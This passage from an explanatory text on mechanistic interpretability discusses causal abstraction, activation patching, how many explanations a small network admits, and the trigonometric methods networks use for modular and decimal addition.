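Causal abstraction uses causal models to make Chalmers's requirement precise. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value, as when someone erases a carry. A network is already a causal model, with activations as its variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that programs can be causal models too. In a Turing machine, for example, the variables can be the cells of the tape at each moment.

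Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the procedure). The condition is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the procedure. Run(L, i) is the full set of values in the network after the intervention, and τ translates them into values of the procedure's variables. For every intervention in an agreed set, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the procedure with it.

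In the simplest case, each variable of the procedure has its own group of units, the groups do not overlap, and any leftover units are ignored. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a constructive abstraction.

If we could intervene only on the input, and the procedure had no variables between input and output, the equation would require only that the network and the procedure give the same outputs, which is the claim about the function. The claim about the mechanism is stronger because it also covers interventions on intermediate values.

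### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a network small enough to run by hand. Its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each 0 or 1 and form two pairs. The task is to determine whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the two values are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Psychologists use versions of this task because it requires recognising a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but researchers have not shown that pigeons can.

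The obvious procedure has two equality tests that feed a third:

- B₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ and x₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

The network has two layers of four units and one output unit. Every unit computes a total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The totals are:

- h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ − x₁, h₃ = x₃ − x₄ and h₄ = x₄ − x₃
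- u₁ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, u₂ = h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂, u₃ = h₁ + h₂ and u₄ = h₃ + h₄
- y = u₁ + u₂ − 0.99u₃ − 0.99u₄

The translation from network to procedure is simple. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, then h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise one is 1 and the other is 0. So B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. The answer C is 1 when y is 0 and 0 when y is positive. The u units have no counterpart in the procedure.

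For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer should be 0. Only h₄ is positive, with a value of 1. This makes u₂ and u₄ equal to 1 and leaves u₁ and u₃ at 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is positive and translates as 0, the correct answer.

For the intervention, we run the network on a second input, 1, 0, 0, 0, and record h₁ and h₂, which are 1 and 0. We then run the first input again with h₁ and h₂ held at these values. Now u₁ and u₂ are both 0, u₃ and u₄ are both 1, and the total for y is −1.98. The unit replaces this with 0, which translates as 1.

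| | First input: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Second input: 1, 0, 0, 0 | First input with h₁ and h₂ from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| u₁ to u₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B₁, B₂ and C in translation | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

To make the same change in the procedure, we take B₁ = 0 from the second input and keep B₂ = 0 from the first. The two values are equal, so C is 1, which matches the network's output. Neither input gives 1 by itself. This answer is wrong for the input 1, 1, 0, 1, but the procedure would also give it if someone overwrote the result of its first test.

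If the inputs are only 0 and 1, the network would give the same answers without u₃ and u₄. These units matter in a fuller version of the example, where each input is a shape represented by two numbers, so one unequal pair of shapes can differ by more than another. If the differences were 3 and 1, u₁ would be 2, which alone would make the network output "not the same relation". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative and corrects the answer. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 journal version of their paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 81 possible inputs for three shapes, which gives 6,561 combinations of inputs for a change to one test and 531,441 for a change to both. They provide code that confirms the equation for this network.

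### Scoring a partial match

The change to h₁ and h₂ was an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter chooses a base input and a source input, records the values of some units when the network runs on the source, and puts those values into the network while it runs on the base. One advantage is that each group of units only takes values that the network produces for some input.

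Few trained networks will match a procedure perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the procedure's output after the corresponding swap. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the measure is ordinary accuracy.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output for all four of its possible inputs, so its ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two intermediate variables to swap, there are 32 possible swaps, and the network disagrees with the procedure on six of them. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25 per cent. The network computes the right function, but not exactly by the stated procedure, at least under the translation that the researchers chose.

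These scores need a baseline. Suppose someone proposed that B₁ corresponds to a unit that has no effect on the equality network's output. With randomly chosen inputs, the base and source have the same value of B₁ half the time, and in those cases the swap should not change the answer. The unit would therefore score 50 per cent.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most, such as the rare patients in the scan example. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the choice of measure open. They suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input, while a rougher one may be enough for others. Other researchers have proposed measuring the largest mismatch instead of the average.

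Showing that a network carries out a procedure also takes much more than finding units that affect its output. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies for finding a neuron or circuit with a causal effect without saying what operation it performs. In one case, researchers located middle layers that carry factual information in a GPT language model, but later work showed that changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model recalls a fact might have led to better predictions.

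### How much translation is too much?

The equality network is easy to translate because its designers gave each test its own units. Training rarely produces such a clear separation. A network can store one fact as the sum of two units' activations, a + b, and another as their difference, a − b. Neither unit alone holds either fact, and changing the first fact without affecting the second requires changing both activations by the same amount.

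This is roughly what happened when researchers trained a network on the equality task. They could not find separate groups of units for the two tests, but they found the procedure when they rotated the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations, like turning the axes of a graph. A rotation loses no information and is easy to undo. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, also uses rotations. It calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment between the algorithm's variables and the network.

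More complicated translations are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the equality task with two intermediate values. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs and copied to the output. Nothing in the circuit tests the second pair separately, and D₁ has no effect on the output. Yet D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair is equal, so we can calculate B₂ from them. Under this translation, the circuit implements the procedure with three equality tests. But to hold B₁ at 1, the experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ so that it tests only the second pair. Most people would probably say the circuit does not really follow the procedure.

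If every reversible translation is allowed, the triviality problem returns. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task would then implement every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept this broad notion of implementation, because an experimenter could in principle use even a strange translation to control the network. But they don't think every true description of this kind explains much.

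In their view, a description is explanatory mainly because it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child passes the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she really uses two tests that feed a third, she should also cope with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was not using a general test of sameness on the faces. The same holds for networks. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, in which causal variables located with simple linear translations helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A contrived translation is unlikely to help, because nothing ensures that the network will handle a new input through the same variables.

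This standard also helps with a network that follows a procedure imperfectly. The invented model from earlier adds by columns but has 14 stored as the total of 6 + 9. We can describe it as doing column addition with a mistake, or as perfectly executing a different procedure that includes the wrong total. The second description does better under the equation because it fits every case. Geiger, Harding and Icard say people might still prefer the first because it is simpler, and so may predict better, and because it may describe what the larger system corrects itself towards. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model also needs to know about the exception, since it makes the model get sums such as 36 + 59 wrong.

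*How Computation Explains* (Richmond, 2022) takes a similarly practical view of brain research. Computational explanations help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and Richmond argues that we can understand how they do this without a theory of what computation ultimately is.

All these views treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject. One reason to hesitate is that interventions may show that a machine carries, but they can't show that carrying gives the right total, which follows from how decimal numerals work. Piccinini explains computation in terms of mechanisms, whose parts interact to produce some result, and the functions those mechanisms have. A computing mechanism has the function of transforming its states by a rule that would apply equally well if the states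 were, say, voltages instead of gear positions. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute, whatever key we write for it. It is less clear whether a network has one. Swaps might show that certain units behave just like a carry, but training adjusted those units only to reduce the loss, so it would still be debatable whether carrying is their function.

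## Can experiments show which procedure a network uses?

Swapping activations can show that a network responds as a stated procedure would, under a stated translation between the two. To conclude that the network uses that procedure, researchers also need reason to think that no other procedure would match equally well. In networks small enough to check, another procedure usually does match equally well.

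### Two ways to search

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding a procedure in a network. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is removed. They then try to work out what each part of the circuit computes. Large models have too many subsets to test, so in practice researchers estimate the effect of each component separately and keep the important ones.

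In the procedure-first strategy, researchers write down a candidate procedure and look for activations that behave like its variables when swapped. Distributed alignment search does this by training the translation between activations and variables so that the swaps match the procedure as often as possible. This strategy can test only procedures that somebody has proposed, and there is no systematic way to propose them.

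### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on networks trained to compute logic functions, including XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures can compute XOR. One computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are 1 (AND), then checks that OR is true and AND is false. Another computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then checks whether either is true. If both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first procedure, but 0 and 0 in the second.

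Their XOR network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three units each, that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

An even smaller, hand-built network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in several ways. Units h₁ and h₂ both compute x₁ + x₂. Unit h₃ computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 2h₃.

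| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h₁ computes OR if we count any value above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". The same goes for h₂. Three of the four combinations of these readings work. We can't read both units as AND, because then all three units would be "false" for the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, which have different outputs.

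These readings are hardly rivals, since h₁ really holds the number of ones, and OR and AND each keep part of that information. Some of the 45,543 readings may be related in the same way. But this would not explain why there are 85 circuits, or what happened with the procedure-first strategy. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate procedures for XOR and searched for units that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both procedures had some. (With AND, OR and negation, they counted 56 procedures for XOR that would fit in a network of this depth.)

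As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the procedure-first one. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

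Nobody can count explanations this way in a language model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

### A translation that does all the work

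Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to particular units. Translations that mix units together give researchers much more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed within each layer, a network matches every algorithm for its task perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
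- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the translation can do the whole calculation itself. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers in some unknown way, and we want to show that it carries. Its activations in a given layer are different for every pair of numbers, so they identify the pair. A complicated enough translation can recover 36 and 59 from them, calculate that there is a carry, and put a 1 in a coordinate reserved for it. The other coordinates hold the rest of the information.

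Now we change the carry to 0, so the procedure's answer becomes 85. Some pattern of activations makes the network print 85, and the translation can turn the altered coordinates into that pattern. The translation must stay reversible, and it can because the listed inputs use so few of the possible activations. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Whoever builds the translation has done the addition, as with the key to the warming rock.

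The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be learned. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which a model should continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate procedure has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order in the completed second sentence as in the first. They tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

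When the translation was a neural network, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Such translations could also match the procedure to trained models that were too small to learn the task. The translation had presumably learned the task itself, because its training rewarded it for making the swaps give the correct results. With linear translations, which can only rotate the coordinates, the match in the largest model became nearly perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's performance.

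### Is a linear translation safe?

An obvious reply is to allow only simple translations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, a simple translation may miss a variable that the model uses, while a complicated translation may appear to reveal one that the model doesn't use.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even simple translations can invent variables. In its thought experiment, a unit added to a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing in the model depends on this unit, so adding it doesn't change the outputs. The model uses a different value to determine whether the next verb is singular or plural.

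Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. For both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n is −0.5, so the model correctly continues with "is". If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we describe the same activations, apart from scaling, by the sum n + g and the difference n − g.

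| | n + g | n − g | n | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, with n + g from the woman | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap turns "is" into "are" even though gender doesn't control the verb, because the translation has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear translations can produce one whenever the two directions exist and separate the cases clearly enough. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

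Sutter and colleagues also found a translation for a plausible variable, the carry in addition. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers had proposed that it might carry, but had failed to find the carry with rotations. Sutter and colleagues gave the translation slightly more freedom, letting it also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. They could then swap the "carry" from 18 + 11, which is zero, into 27 + 64, aiming to change the answer from 91 to 81. These swaps worked far more often than with rotations alone.

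But one direction in this two-dimensional space separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. This does not prove that Llama never uses these dimensions, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also store a carry in another, non-linear way. Still, a successful swap is not enough to show that a model carries.

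Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property: it must contain information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. The apparent carry in Llama meets the first condition but probably not the second. A swap can change a network's output through a route that the network does not normally use, so the change alone does not show that the network normally uses the information. Removing the supposed variable is therefore a valuable extra check.

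### Must there be only one explanation?

Another reply is to require the explanation to work on new inputs, which helped in the experiment on indirect objects. Sutter and colleagues found that the match produced by a learned translation held on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, but failed on names that were not in the training data. The strength of such a test therefore depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data.

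Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat success on new data as one of several virtues of a good explanation. Another is simplicity, though they point out that different measures of it, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the length of its description, can rank the same explanations differently. A third virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, minus its complexity, and consider it hard to vary if no small change would improve this score. A complicated translation that could be adjusted to fit any procedure does badly by this standard, because a different choice would have fit the data just as well.

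These virtues help rule out contrived explanations but may still leave several good ones. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that works, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

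This is reasonable if the explanations predict the same outputs for everything the person plans to use the network for. It is less reassuring if they agree on all the sums anyone has tried but disagree on longer ones. Then which explanation is correct affects whether to trust the network, and researchers can find out by testing longer sums. If the explanations agree on every possible input, choosing between them matters for a claim about the mechanism but not for a claim about the function.

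Experiments may also be able to show whether two networks use the same procedure without identifying that procedure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by changing parts that do not seem to matter for the task. They then check whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If there is no consistent difference, the models probably share an explanation. The result is a score from 0 to 1.

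Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. They also compared language models on identifying indirect objects. The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but it is not fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts of the models they could safely change.

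### What a claim about mechanism costs

Even when researchers agree on what to measure, they can run only a limited number of interventions. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many they need. It considers claims that some quantity computed from the mechanism is above or below a threshold, such as "at most three components carry the answer". A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough to assert the claim. It has error level α if the probability of asserting a false claim is at most α, whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

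The number of interventions depends on D\*, the information distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false:

D\*(θ) = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ ranges over all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is an experiment the researcher can perform, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its possible outcomes if θ is the mechanism. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how strongly one trial favours θ over θ′ on average. It is the average logarithm of the outcome's probability under θ divided by its probability under θ′. The researcher chooses the mix of experiments that best separates the actual mechanism from the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from it.

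If D\* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D\* interventions on average, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05, the evidence has to favour the truth by about 20 to 1, so the numerator is log 20, or about 3. If D\* = 0.01, the certificate needs an average of at least 3/0.01, or about 300, interventions.

Suppose the claim is that swapping certain components changes the model's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 95 per cent, D\* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 interventions. At 91 per cent, D\* is about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90 per cent roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. He and colleagues prove that suitable certificates approach the minimum as α gets smaller. In simulated audits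 of one model family at α = 0.05, the median number of interventions was 2.3 times the minimum.

D\* can also be zero if a mechanism that falsifies the claim would give exactly the same results in every experiment the researcher is allowed to perform. For example, one network might add by columns and another might look up every sum in a stored table, with both always right. If we can only ask for sums, no number of questions will tell us which network we have. He and colleagues constructed such a pair. One network has feedback loops between four units and the other is a simple chain, but their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way after a fixed delay. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds in about four trials.

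A claim can also take many interventions to certify when it seems to be true by a wide margin. Suppose we define the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components whose swap works more than 90 per cent of the time. In one model, swapping a particular pair of components works 90.1 per cent of the time, and no other set of fewer than five gets close to 90. The circuit size is two, so the claim "at most four components are enough" seems to hold easily. But if the pair's success rate fell by 0.1 percentage points, the circuit size would jump to at least five. Certifying the claim therefore means distinguishing 90.1 from 90 per cent, which takes more than half a million interventions. The number of interventions needed depends on how close the mechanism is to such a jump, regardless of the margin in the reported size.

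### Certified claims about attention heads

He and colleagues applied this to attention heads, components of language models that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They gave a model two prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, and swapped the outputs of some heads at the last token. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the other prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

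The first comparison covered ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. All ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on indirect objects. With a threshold of 90 per cent, one head was enough in two models, two heads were needed in four, and three heads in three. In the last model no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. Circuits also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent for most of training while the success rate of the best single head fell from 93 to 29 per cent.

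Researchers often try many sets of heads on a batch of prompts and report a set that passes the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. Using it, they asserted the false claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The main problem is that one of the hundreds of candidate sets is likely to do well by luck. Their own certificates allow for this, and using them led to no such false claims in 3,600 audits.

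They then audited seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and predicted how many interventions it would require. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. Finding promising heads and estimating their success rates had taken another 8 million interventions on stored activations.

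Showing that one small set of heads is enough takes less computation than showing that no smaller set would be, because the second claim requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

The certified claims are much narrower than "the model follows this procedure". A typical one is that, for pairs of prompts from a particular collection, swapping at most three heads at the last token changes the preferred answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows where the answer can be changed near the end of the calculation. It doesn't show what the heads compute, how the model worked out which name was repeated, or whether the same heads matter in ordinary text. A different set of heads might also pass the test.

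He and colleagues note that the same certificates would work for directions that a researcher has found by training a translation, such as the apparent carry in Llama. If swaps of that direction succeeded often enough, an auditor could validly certify their success rate, even though Llama adds almost as well without the direction.

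## How does neural computation differ from symbolic calculation?

If the direction found in Llama is not its real carry, the model may store the carry elsewhere or add without one. Researchers have studied how networks add, first in small networks trained only on arithmetic and then in language models that learned it from text. The computations they found differ from column addition in most respects, though some are orderly enough to count as procedures.

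### What column addition has

Column addition works on symbols. Each digit is one of ten, with no values in between, so a reader takes a crooked 6 as a 6 and the small error in writing doesn't affect the sum. The same rule applies to every column: add the digits and the incoming carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry the rest. A person can read or erase the carry on its own. The procedure also takes as many steps as the sum needs. In 999,999 + 1, for example, a carry passes through all six columns.

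A neural network can add two numbers with a single unit whose weights are both 1, which turns the inputs 36 and 59 into 95. But a language model receives numbers as tokens rather than quantities. In GPT-J, the token "36" becomes a list of 4,096 activations, and to answer correctly the model has to give the token "95" a higher score than every other token.

A neural network's intermediate values are graded, so an activation can fall between the values that stand for 6 and for 7, and the hardware usually keeps only two or three significant digits of it. Many units work in parallel, so the network can reach the same answer by several routes. The number of layers is fixed, at 28 in GPT-J and 32 in Llama 3 8B, however long the sum is. A model that answers immediately therefore has to work out all the carries in one pass through the layers, while one that writes out its working gets another pass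 for every token.

A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out carrying in addition. Chip designers use "carry-lookahead" circuits, which compute many carries at once instead of passing each one along. This takes more components, but a network with enough units could do the same.

### An old dispute about symbols

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain an important pattern in thought. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this because both thoughts have the same parts, combined by the same rules. They held that a network either lacks such parts and cannot explain the pattern, or has them and is just one way of building a symbol system. Paul Smolensky replied that the precise laws describe the network's activations, and that symbolic rules only approximate the result,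 much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

A small experiment shows that training can produce something like a variable. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to solve problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where the answer is the sum's remainder after division by 59. The training data left out about 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, in every form, and never put a or b first in an addition. The network still got 99.6 per cent of additions right when variables appeared in positions new to them, and 99.4 per cent when the pair of numbers was new.

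Attention heads fetched the numbers assigned to the variables, and a later part of the network added them in the same way as it adds numbers written directly in the problem. When Exoo and colleagues ran this later part alone, it was right on 99.94 per cent of all pairs. For 12 letters and 59 numbers, the network has roughly the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, but the part that adds uses waves instead of manipulating digits.

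### Addition by rotation

Addition modulo 7 gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. One way to compute this is to treat each number n as n sevenths of a full turn of a pointer. Turning the pointer five sevenths and then four sevenths makes nine sevenths, or one full turn plus two sevenths. The full turn brings the pointer back to its start, so it ends at 2.

A network can represent the pointer's direction by two activations, the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then combine two turns x and y with a standard identity:

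cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The cosine and sine of five sevenths of a turn are −0.22 and −0.97, and those of four sevenths are −0.90 and −0.43. The identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of two sevenths of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between the pointer and the direction for c. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours still score 0.62. The network can widen this gap by repeating the calculation with every number turned twice as far and adding the two scores.

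| Candidate answer to 5 + 4 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The transformer used five main frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. When the five frequencies are counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

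Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so those frequencies had been slightly harmful.

They had trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The rotation method had been forming since about the 1,400th pass, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

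This is a procedure in a fairly full sense, because it has a short list of steps, works for pairs that weren't in the training data, and has intermediate values that researchers can find and remove with the expected effect. But the steps are approximate. A simple formula at a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 units, and less in the others. The answer is still exact because the network outputs whichever answer has the highest score, so errors that don't change which score is highest have no effect, as with the crooked 6. The procedure has no columns or carries, and its angles for modulus 113 don't work for any other modulus.

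In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer transformers solve the problem with a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, networks without attention used every distinct frequency, while transformers used far fewer. Rotation also appears outside text models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

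Multiplication seemed messier because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. Multiplying numbers is therefore the same as adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to add the exponents by rotation. Whether the network seemed to follow a short procedure had depended on how researchers ordered the numbers.

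### Circles and digits in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for rotation in three models that had learned arithmetic from general text. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the activations for a number roughly follow a "generalized helix", which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the position for 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, they add up to 0.95 of a turn, so the sum is 95, though a small error there could turn it into 94 or 96.

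To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem, replaced the activations for the first number with a helix approximation for another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The score rose by 7.2 with the helix, 8.3 with the other number's actual activations, and 6.1 with a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is reassuring because a flexible translation can easily seem to reveal a variable that isn't there.

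In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the trigonometric identity. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition.

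GPT-J represents numbers on circles as well as along a line for size. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the circles protect against noise. In preliminary tests, they estimated that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added along the line instead. They compare the model's use of circles to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules.

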